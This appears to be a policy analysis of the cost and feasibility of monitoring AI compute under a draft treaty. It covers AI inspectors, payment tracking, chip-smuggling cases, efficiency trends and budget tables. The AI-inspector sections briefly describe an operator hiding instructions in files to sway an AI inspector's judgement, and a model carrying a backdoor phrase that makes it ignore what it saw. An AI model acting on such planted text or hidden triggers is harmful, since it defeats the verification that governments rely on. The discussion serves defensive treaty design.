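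Repeating the check each month helps less than it seems to, because a disguise that fools the classifier in the first month of a forbidden run will probably fool it in later months. If the checks were independent, a four-month run with an even chance of escaping each one would have only a 6 per cent chance of escaping all four. Because they are not independent, the chance would be higher.

### What it would cost to trust an AI inspector

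The savings described so far depend on the AI doing its work honestly and on both sides believing that it does. An American data centre operator might fear that a Chinese-built AI inspector would copy its secrets, and China might fear that an American-built one would overlook American violations. Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the hardware or hidden a flaw in the model, such as a phrase that made it ignore what it had seen.

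Baker and colleagues suggest running sensitive checks on small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. They also call for open hardware designs, ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and tests for data or code that an operator has built to fool the checks. Much of this still needs research. They think methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are the most ready to use now. These methods are also among the hardest to automate, because a whistleblower has to trust whoever receives the information.

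These costs would come to roughly $340 million a year. A secured cluster of 64 H100s at each of the 500 large sites would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices, or $200 million a year spread over five years. A staff of 600 to examine the hardware, attack the system in tests and review its mistakes would add $144 million a year. Including these costs raises the middle estimate for scope C from $4.3 billion to about $4.6 billion, a fifth less than the original $5.8 billion. If AI cut the cost of its share of the work by only a factor of three, the saving would be 13 per cent.

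Each government could instead bring its own AI inspector and compare the results. Running two models costs little compared with employing two people, and a hidden flaw in one would be unlikely to affect the other. People would need to review only the cases where the models disagreed. An operator could still fool both models with the same false data, and every disagreement could become a diplomatic dispute.

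The regime's own rules might also limit which AI models its monitors could use. Unless the draft treaty made an exception to its limits on training, they would have to rely on models trained before the ban or on small new ones. An exception would give the monitors the kind of system the treaty forbids.

People would probably still have to make the final accusation. The IAEA already faces suspicion about its use of AI. Citizen Portal quotes its director general, Rafael Grossi, rejecting the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said AI helps to filter and sort information, while inspectors draw the conclusions. A government that can discredit a finding about a nuclear plant by blaming a computer will try the same with a finding about a data centre.

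### Could an AI inspector keep secrets?

The best argument for AI inspectors may be confidentiality rather than savings on wages. An AI inspector could examine a company's code inside a sealed computer, report whether the work follows the rules, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector can't forget the code afterwards. States might therefore give an AI inspector access they would refuse to a person. This would make some powerful checks more acceptable, including activity signatures, which currently expose an operator's code to human inspectors.

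Limiting an AI inspector's output works well for protecting the model itself. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 6.4 trillion bits. An inspector that could send only one "yes" or "no" a day would release 365 bits a year, so it could never leak a meaningful part of the model.

It works less well for ideas. A "no" is of little use without an explanation, since the other side will deny the violation and other governments will ask for proof. A one-page explanation might contain 3,000 characters, enough to describe a valuable new training method. The two sides could agree on a fixed list of short reasons, such as "the run used more compute than declared", and keep the detailed evidence sealed unless they opened it together. That would reduce the leak but make the accusation harder to prove.

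The host could also defeat a sealed inspector by controlling what it sees. An operator could show it a harmless program while the chips ran a different one, or hide instructions in the files to change the AI's judgement. To rule this out, the inspector needs a trustworthy connection to the chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. They expect engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips.

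Some states also refuse inspectors because they object to foreign officials on their territory or don't want to reveal where a military facility is. A sealed computer might ease the first objection, but somebody from the other side would still have to install it, inspect its seals and replace it when it broke. Its presence at a secret military site would confirm the location. AI inspectors are therefore most likely to gain extra access at commercial data centres that operators have already declared, where the main worry is the theft of models and code.

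## Could financial tracking replace some inspections?

Financial tracking would replace few inspections, because banks can see who paid for chips but not where the chips are or what they compute. It could still help inspectors decide where to look. Adding it to the regime would cost about $400 million a year. Companies would pay most of that, as they do for anti-money-laundering controls, the closest existing system.

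### What payments could reveal

The threshold quantity of 100 H100s costs about $3 million, which is a large purchase for a company with no staff, no history and no obvious use for the chips. Orders for transformers and cooling would also stand out at 10,000 H100s, but not at 100, because a supermarket buys similar equipment.

Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, a forbidden four-month run on 100 rented H100s would cost about $700,000. The customer could save the partly trained model every few weeks and continue with another cloud company under another name. But a cloud company, unlike a bank, knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore require identity checks on compute users as well as chip buyers.

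Smuggling cases suggest other warning signs to look for. ALX Solutions, a California company, sent goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but its money came from Hong Kong and China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. In Florida, prosecutors allege that smugglers bought chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes as a front. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports $3.89 million in wire transfers from China in that case. A bank or chip seller could have noticed either pattern without inspecting any chips.

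### From a customer check to an investigation

In the United States, a bank must identify a company that opens an account, find out who its main owners are, and ask what it does. Software then compares the company's payments with what the bank expects and flags any that differ for an employee to review. If a payment still looks suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer.

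The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit. Police and other agencies search its database, and if they open a case they can demand the full bank records. When the money crosses a border, they often need help from another country's unit. The *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) of the Egmont Group, an association of national financial intelligence units, describes work on automating the exchange of information among its members.

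Chip sellers can check their customers before a sale. IAPS recommends that they use software to search company filings for hidden owners, and that they check whether a customer's planned use of the chips fits its usual business. These checks can't track the chips after the sale. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a related weakness in a January 2025 US plan to limit how many chips most countries could buy. Buyers would have reported their own totals, so a company that had used up its quota could have had another company buy for it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the plan.

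### The Hao Global case

Alan Hao Hsu's case is a good test of what payment records can add, because he pleaded guilty. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. His Texas company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help fund the scheme. The Wire China reports that Hao Global bought thousands of chips from Lenovo, and that court documents give no sign that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

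KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that the prosecutor called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. The money it received included transfers from a logistics company in Hong Kong. A bank that compared the transfers with the size of the business would have had grounds for suspicion as soon as large sums arrived. But the Justice Department's account doesn't mention a bank report or give dates for individual transfers. Investigators may therefore have used the bank records only to prove a case they had started from something else.

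Hsu was arrested in May 2025, about seven months after the scheme began. The prosecutor said investigators had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving the country. If the other $60 million worth did leave, that would be about 1,900 H100s at 2025 prices, enough to complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

Other cases took longer. ALX Solutions received $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, and Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) dates the arrests to 2 August 2025, 19 months later. The Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, another Californian dealer, on 1 October 2026 in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that his company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, according to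 the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui had declared Malaysia as one of the destinations, so software that checked only for a mismatch between payer and destination would have missed those payments. To catch them, a reviewer would have had to ask why shipping companies were paying for AI servers.

Bank records can still expose deceptions that fool inspectors. In a related scheme, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, which might deceive a customs officer but wouldn't change the payment. A much larger case involved servers worth about $2.5 billion. A contractor for the server maker Super Micro helped set up dummy servers for an American official to inspect in December 2025. The real servers had already gone to China, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super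 Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

### Who pays for the existing system

FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* lists a 2026 budget of $185.2 million for 270 posts. FinCEN received nearly 29 million filings in the 2025 fiscal year, most of them routine reports of large cash transactions, so it spends about $6 per filing.

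The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is cheaper still. It is an intergovernmental body that sets the world's standards against money laundering, according to its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025), but it doesn't monitor payments itself. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, published before June 2023, reported a budget of €12.9 million, of which €9.35 million paid the salaries of a 71-person secretariat.

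Banks spend far more, although nobody knows exactly how much. The best independent evidence is a US Government Accountability Office study of 11 American banks. In 2018 the three smallest each spent about 2 per cent of their operating expenses on these rules, and the three largest each spent less than 1 per cent. American banks' operating expenses are roughly $600 billion a year, so 1 per cent would be $6 billion, or 32 times FinCEN's budget. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, however. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in a large number, published a figure about ten times as high, $61 billion in 2023 for the United States and Canada. Its survey also covered more kinds of company and more kinds of financial crime.

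FinCEN estimates that its recent deregulation will save the public about $86 billion over ten years, an average of 46 times its own budget each year. That also implies a heavy private burden, though an agency has reason to make such savings look large. One of the changes would also make a compute regime's work harder, because it narrowed the rules requiring companies to tell the government who really owned them.

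### What the money buys

Financial tracking recovers little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, later found that its members confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. Both figures depend on guesses about how much criminals earn.

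Chip smugglers may be easier to catch than drug dealers, because they have to buy from a few manufacturers and their distributors. A regime could also succeed by finding the chips, even if it recovered no money. It would therefore probably detect more than 1 per cent of hidden purchases.

The rate of false alarms is more relevant. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them around 2017. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, so 96 per cent of alerts led to no report. At the banks that kept track, investigators typically followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. These rates imply one follow-up for every 625 alerts.

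The banks want lighter rules, so they have reason to stress how little investigators use their reports. A report can also be useful years later without anyone contacting the bank. In FinCEN's 2024 survey, 89 per cent of the police and regulators who had searched its data said it had led to the detection and deterrence of illegal activity. That survey has the opposite bias, since it covered only people who chose to use the database and didn't count unread reports.

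Machine learning could reduce the number of false alarms. Google says its software found two to four times as much suspicious activity at the bank HSBC while cutting alerts by 60 per cent, but Google sells the software. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ran a more independent test, using artificial payment data in which its researchers had planted laundering schemes. Methods that combined data from many banks found up to three times as many complex schemes as each bank's separate rules did, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. Neither result shows how well such software would find a chip buyer who had studied how it works. FinCEN plans to assess its own AI tools during 2026 and 2027.

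### Where the payment trail ends

A government that builds a secret data centre can pay for it from its own budget, through its own banks. Any reports those banks filed would go to a financial intelligence unit that answers to the same government. China is a member of the FATF, but membership doesn't give foreign investigators access to Chinese bank records. Russia's membership has been suspended since February 2023.

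Buying domestically made chips doesn't require a foreign payment. If a Chinese factory sold chips to a Chinese ministry in yuan, no foreign bank would need to handle the money. Monitors at the factory could still count the chips, which is one reason payment records can't replace on-site monitoring. Chinese companies have also used intermediaries to order chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Those payments do cross a border, and CSIS cites chips that reached Huawei this way.

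Investigators could use bank records to reconstruct many of the chip purchases made before the regime began, if governments gave them access. American banks must keep most records for five years. If the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every nine months over that time, its owners bought about 99 per cent of today's capacity within those five years. Investigators would have to start early, because banks may discard the records while the chips still work. Old payment records also don't show where a chip is now.

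If the United States imposed the regime without other states' consent, it could still use its position in the financial system. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so it can watch many of them and cut off companies that help smugglers. FinCEN has already cut the Cambodian conglomerate Huione off from the American financial system for laundering money. But frequent use of this power would encourage other states to pay in their own currencies, and the United States could then track fewer payments.

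### What compute tracking would cost

A compute regime could add its checks to the existing financial tracking system instead of building a new one. The table gives a middle estimate of the cost. The cost per analyst is FinCEN's average, including computers and contractors. The cost per alert is what the Bank Policy Institute's 19 banks spent on compliance, divided by the number of alerts they reviewed. The other numbers are assumptions.

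| Part | Assumption | Annual cost, $ million | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts | 150 posts at $686,000 | 103 | Governments |
| Body that sets the standards | As large as the FATF | 15 | Governments |
| Checks by chip sellers | 50,000 sales at $2,000 each | 100 | Companies |
| Checks by cloud companies | 50,000 customers at $1,000 each | 50 | Companies |
| New monitoring rules at banks | 1,000 banks at $100,000 each | 100 | Companies |
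| Review of alerts | 200,000 alerts at $150 each | 30 | Companies |
| **Total** | | **398** | **70 per cent companies** |

Without the banks and cloud companies, the total would fall to about $220 million, but the regime could no longer track shell companies' funding or rented chips. The total could also rise to $1 billion or more. If banks also had to screen purchases of transformers and cooling equipment, and this raised American banks' spending on money-laundering controls by a tenth, those banks alone would pay another $600 million.

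The $398 million comes on top of the costs already estimated for scope C. It raises the middle estimate from $5.8 billion to $5.9 billion for monitoring and from $4.3 billion to $4.6 billion for compliance.

Financial tracking would have to prevent about 20,000 visits a year, at $20,000 each, to pay for itself. The middle case for scope C includes only 10,000 visits to suspicious buildings, so tracking would cost more than it saved even if it made all of them unnecessary. In the high case, officials visit a million buildings, and tracking would pay for itself if it ruled out 2 per cent of them.

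The regime could also save $400 million by visiting each small declared cluster twice a year instead of three times. But the chance of catching a four-month run would fall from 70 to 56 per cent. Payment records couldn't make up the difference, because the owner of a declared cluster has already bought its chips legally and doesn't need to make any unusual payment to misuse them.

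## Would evasion grow faster than monitoring?

Evasion would probably grow faster than monitoring unless governments limited both chip production and research into AI algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a forbidden training run needs, and small groups of chips are much harder to find than large ones. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds each year, an equally effective search for hidden sites would cost nearly $150 billion a year after three years, up from $200 million now. With limits on research, it might cost $2 billion or $3 billion a year by then.

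The answer depends on both the monitor's cost of keeping the detection probability constant and an evader's cost of reaching a given capability. These costs can change separately. Cheaper chips, for example, help an evader without making inspections cheaper.

### A growth rule for checking chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. If it triples, a training run that needed 100 chips for four months would need about 33 chips for the same time. Governments would also have to lower the legal limit, because a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a more capable model than before.

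The sampling formula shows what this does to the monitor's cost, since inspectors must check about 3N/D chips to detect the removal of D from N declared ones. Suppose that over a year the stock of chips grows by a factor g, algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, and inspection productivity (the number of checks a dollar buys) by a factor p. N becomes g times larger, D becomes a times smaller, and each check costs p times less. The annual cost therefore grows by the factor:

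g × a / p

If the stock stays fixed while efficiency triples and productivity doubles each year, the cost grows by 50% a year. After three years, it is about 3.4 times the starting cost.

More powerful chips don't change the result. If each new chip does the work of two old ones, inspectors have half as many chips to count, but an evader also needs half as many.

AI seems likely to deliver much less than a yearly doubling of productivity. Even if AI could do enough of the work to cut the regime's annual cost by about half, from $5.8 billion to $3.1 billion, productivity would grow by a factor of 1.9. Over three years, that is a factor of about 1.2 a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the cost of checking a fixed stock would still grow by a factor of 2.5 a year.

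### Counting has a ceiling, but searching does not

The rule overstates the cost once the threshold quantity falls to a few chips, because inspectors can't check more chips than exist. So the table uses the exact formula, for 40 million chips, four rounds of checks a year and $25 a check. It assumes that efficiency triples each year and productivity stays the same.

| Years from now | Threshold quantity, chips | Share of chips to check each round | Annual cost |
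|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | $0.1 billion |
| 1 | 33 | 9% | $0.3 billion |
| 2 | 11 | 24% | $0.9 billion |
| 3 | 4 | 55% | $2.2 billion |
| 4 | 1 | 91% | $3.6 billion |
| Full census | Any | 100% | $4.0 billion |

A regime could afford a full census, which would cost less than the $5.8 billion middle estimate for scope C, but the census would cover only declared chips.

The search for undeclared sites has no comparable ceiling. In the earlier estimate, the list of candidate buildings grew tenfold when the target shrank from 10,000 chips to 1,000, and a hundredfold when it shrank from 1,000 to 100. Below 1,000 chips, the list therefore grows roughly with the square of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, officials must look for sites a third as large and consider nine times as many buildings.

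*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why smaller data centres are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The paper cites a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

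Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies may have better tools. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first as the threshold quantity falls. They consider tracking new chips and monitoring known ones more robust, because neither depends on recognising a building from outside.

### Current growth rates

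The stock of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, if Epoch AI's expected doubling time of nine months is right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a 1.5-fold annual increase in the computation a dollar buys and combines this with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Together, these gains would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 4.5 each year. The price of enough chips for a four-month run would fall from $3 million to about $670,000 after one year and $33,000 after three, roughly the 2025 price of one H100. The evader's actual costs would fall more slowly, because skilled staff would not get cheaper and a working regime would raise the price of unregistered chips.

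Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the most important of these rates and the hardest to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year, and the interval corresponds to growth of between about 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

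Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but the three families give estimates from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times.

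MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. It tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that set records for reaching a given capability with the least training compute. The median reduction is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60-fold. The author expects a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

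A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the result an overestimate but agreed that three times a year is too low. Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Latecomers can train on the outputs of better models (distillation), which estimates based only on initial training leave out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of about three times a year agree only by coincidence, because two concern training and the third concerns the cost of using a finished model.

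The catch-up rate is probably too pessimistic for a compute regime. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so an evader gains little by copying one. To build a more dangerous model, the evader needs algorithms that go beyond the best existing models, and has nobody to copy them from.

Small evaders may also benefit less from efficiency gains than the averages imply. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, but acknowledge that it might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes the same weakness and calls for measurements at several scales. If the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, the threshold quantity would shrink more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

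### When the threshold quantity reaches 16 chips

The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would now take about two years to complete a forbidden run. If efficiency triples each year, an equivalent run would take eight months a year from now and less than three months two years from now.

The table shows how long the threshold quantity for a four-month run would take to fall from 100 chips to the unmonitored limit, and then to a single chip.

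| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Time to reach 16 chips | Time to reach one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | *From AGI to ASI* | 20 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 12 months | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | MIRI, expectation for the next year | 7 months | 18 months |
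| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | 14 months |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would lower the threshold quantity from 100 chips to 14 with little warning.

Once 16 chips are enough, the regime must either accept the gap or monitor smaller clusters. If 1 per cent of the world's AI compute is in clusters below the limit, averaging four H100-equivalents each, there would be 100,000 more clusters to monitor. Visiting each three times a year would cost $6 billion a year, more than the middle estimate for all of scope C. Buying the chips would cost about $12.5 billion at 2025 prices, which would be cheaper than visits after roughly two years.

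Even then, gaming computers would remain, and far more people own them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

These dates assume that a run of 10^24 FLOP is already dangerous, which it probably isn't with present algorithms. The largest models at the end of 2025 used up to about 600 times as much compute, judging by Epoch AI's comparisons. If danger begins just beyond those models, the true threshold quantity for four months is closer to 60,000 chips. That number would take almost six years to fall to 100 if efficiency tripled each year, or three and a half years at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. The low limit gives governments several years of safety margin, but it also requires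 them to monitor small clusters from the start.

### Training spread over many sites

So far the threshold quantity has meant chips in one place. If developers can train a model across many sites, an evader doesn't need 100 chips at any single site.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest decentralized projects used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest ordinary runs. Their scale has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest ordinary runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough chips to do so this decade.

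That would reassure a government that wanted to control only the largest runs. But the biggest dispersed project had already reached 60 per cent of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The largest active network in the article performed 9 × 10^17 operations a second, so it could complete a run of 10^24 in 13 days. These projects show that dispersed runs are technically possible at the scale the treaty would ban. They don't prove that anyone could do the same in secret, because they are public and a regime would have registered many of their chips.

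Spreading training across sites wastes some compute. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold penalty at 10,000 sites. If efficiency triples each year, the gain offsets even the sixfold penalty in 20 months.

With the smaller penalty, the threshold quantity rises from 100 chips to 150, or about ten of the largest clusters the draft leaves unmonitored. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report a similar concern among experts on cloud computing. If someone could split a job across about ten clusters, monitors might have to set their thresholds ten times lower. In the draft treaty, this would reduce the limit from 16 chips to one or two. Tang and Tran add that lower thresholds would subject researchers, start-ups and other lawful users to more logging and identity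 checks.

Barnett suggests other responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and requiring internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. The memory cap looks cheaper, since governments could enforce it when chips are sold. Watching internet traffic would add a new class of companies to the regime, and Barnett thinks a competent evader might defeat it.

### How many chips may already be hidden

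Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues put the number in China at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Court cases provide a rough minimum. The goods in the Hao Global, Lui and Super Micro cases were worth about $3 billion, which would buy at most 95,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Some of these shipments are only alleged, and authorities stopped others, but other smugglers have probably not been caught.

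Production records give an upper limit on how much compute evaders might have. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those could belong to ordinary companies that Epoch AI hasn't identified, so this isn't an estimate of smuggling.

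Legal sales add to the work of registering chips. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million of them. Exporters would have records of these chips, but the United States would find it very hard to verify who used them after they arrived.

Even the low estimate of a hundred thousand hidden chips is 1,000 times the threshold quantity. If efficiency triples each year, the same chips will be equivalent to 27,000 times the threshold quantity after three years, even if nobody smuggles another one. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year, about half would remain after three years, but they could still achieve about 14 times as much outside the rules as the full stock could at the start.

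A regime that can detect the loss of 100 declared chips may therefore miss most of the danger. Finding the chips that are hidden when the regime starts would probably improve security more than checking the register more precisely.

### Three cases

The balance between evasion and monitoring depends heavily on what else governments restrict. The table compares the position now with three possible outcomes after three years:

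- With free growth, the chip stock keeps doubling every nine months and efficiency triples each year.
- With frozen production, governments stop the manufacture of AI chips but leave research alone, so efficiency still triples.
- With frozen production and limited research, efficiency grows only 1.5 times a year. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has tried such limits.

Inspectors become 20% more productive each year. The search begins with sites of 1,000 chips and a 50% chance of finding a given site within a year. As efficiency rises, the search targets smaller sites, so that the largest site likely to escape detection can do no more than before. The search cost, however, includes no productivity gain, because AI can do little of the work of visiting buildings.

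| | Now | Free growth | Frozen production | Frozen production, limited research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, million H100-equivalents | 40 | 640 | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold quantity for four months, chips | 100 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Size of site the search must find, chips | 1,000 | 37 | 37 | 296 |
| Annual cost of checking declared chips | $0.1 billion | $21 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.2 billion |
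| Annual cost of examining buildings | $0.2 billion | $146 billion | $146 billion | $2.3 billion |

The $21 billion figure is somewhat too high because it counts every H100-equivalent as a separate chip. The $146 billion figure is even less reliable. It depends on the list of candidate buildings continuing to grow at the same pace below 100 chips, to about 15 million. No government would pay for that many visits, so in practice the search would stop working.

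Freezing production makes the register much cheaper and stops new chips from reaching hidden sites. The freeze also looks feasible while so few plants can make advanced chips. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold. But a freeze doesn't reduce the cost of searching for chips that are already hidden, because better algorithms still make them more useful.

A freeze might also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that AI companies' staff has been growing by between almost 100 and 140 per cent a year. Past efficiency gains came while the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments were both growing. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency might improve more slowly, in which case the frozen-production column is too pessimistic.

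With limits on research, the middle estimate for scope C would rise from $5.8 billion a year to about $8.6 billion after three years, including headquarters. If the limits worked less well and efficiency doubled each year instead of growing by a factor of 1.5, examining buildings would cost about $13 billion.

Governments would have to enforce the research limits on people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover many of them. Barnett adds that a secret state programme would have trouble recruiting top researchers without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its laboratories too.

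These limits would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the concern of a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without needing more hardware. The threshold quantity might then fall as much within months as it would in three years of steady growth, and rules that were adequate at the start could very quickly become inadequate.

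### Who gains more from AI progress?

Some researchers think that falling compute needs will eventually make any fixed threshold ineffective. Scher and colleagues argue that if efficiency keeps rising, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise describes the worry that soon after the most advanced models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves. It adds that this depends on how fast software improves.

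A leaked model would speed this up. Barnett notes that a model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone. If a dangerous model leaked, the threshold quantity would immediately drop to the few chips needed to run it, and limits on training would no longer help against that model.

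The opposing view is that the monitor starts with large advantages and can keep them. It has perhaps 40 times as much compute as the smuggled chips provide, even under the high estimate of smuggling. Better algorithms multiply both sides' compute equally, so they don't change this ratio. The monitor can also restrict the supply of new chips and use AI to examine evidence.

The monitor can also combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to interviews and national intelligence. If the six were truly independent and each had an even chance of detecting a violation, a violator would escape them all less than 2 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues designed the system for large projects, and much of it doesn't exist yet.

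Monitors are also less likely to learn of a small project from its participants. If each participant has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent with 50 participants and 10 per cent with five. If AI tools reduce the number of people needed to run a training project, the tools could help evaders more than AI analysis helps the monitor.

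The 40-to-1 compute advantage matters only if the lawful side can use it to offset the harm from a smaller hidden project. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because some attacks may take far fewer resources than the defences against them. A single project with enough chips could then cause a disaster however much compute the monitor had. Their treaty would also stop the monitor from using its larger stock of chips to build more capable AI.

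A dominant power that kept advanced AI for itself wouldn't have that restriction, and might develop much better tools for finding hidden chips. But its research would keep improving the algorithms, and if those leaked, evaders could use them on chips they already had. Its lead would therefore depend on keeping its models and methods secret for as long as the regime lasted.

On present evidence, the monitor could probably stay ahead of projects that need 10,000 chips, at least for several years, but it is much less likely to stay ahead of projects that need 100. The dispute is therefore largely about how soon dangerous work that now needs 10,000 chips will need only 100. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take a little over four years.

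The most useful measurement for narrowing the disagreement would be the rate of efficiency gains in small training runs, especially among researchers whose staff and chips stay constant. If efficiency grew by less than about 1.2 times a year, gains in inspection productivity could keep the cost of checking a fixed stock of chips from rising. If the rate stayed at three times a year or more, limits on chips alone would fail.

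Governments could also test the search by hiding clusters of 100 chips in ordinary buildings and recording how many the searchers found and at what cost. The high estimate for scope C assumes that it takes a million visits to have an even chance of finding such a site, and the test would show whether better leads could reduce that number. Another trial could compare factory output with the chips owners can present for inspection, which would show whether the number already missing is closer to 100,000 or a million.

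## Could the regime be paid for indefinitely?

The world could afford the regime as long as its cost grew no faster than the economy. It is much less certain that governments would keep paying. The IAEA's regular budget is about one dollar of every 230,000 the world produces, yet in June 2026 the agency was two months from running out of money.

### How large is the cost?

The table compares the annual cost of scope C, the widest version of the regime, with three much larger sums. It uses round figures of $120 trillion for world output and $2.7 trillion for military spending. The last column uses the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres. The first three rows include the costs of both monitoring and compliance.

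| Estimate for scope C | Annual cost, $ billion | Share of world output | Share of military spending | Share of the four companies' investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.7 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Middle, with financial tracking | 10.5 | 0.009% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| High | 87 | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |
| After three years of free growth in chips and algorithms (checks and building searches only) | 167 | 0.14% | 6% | 23% |

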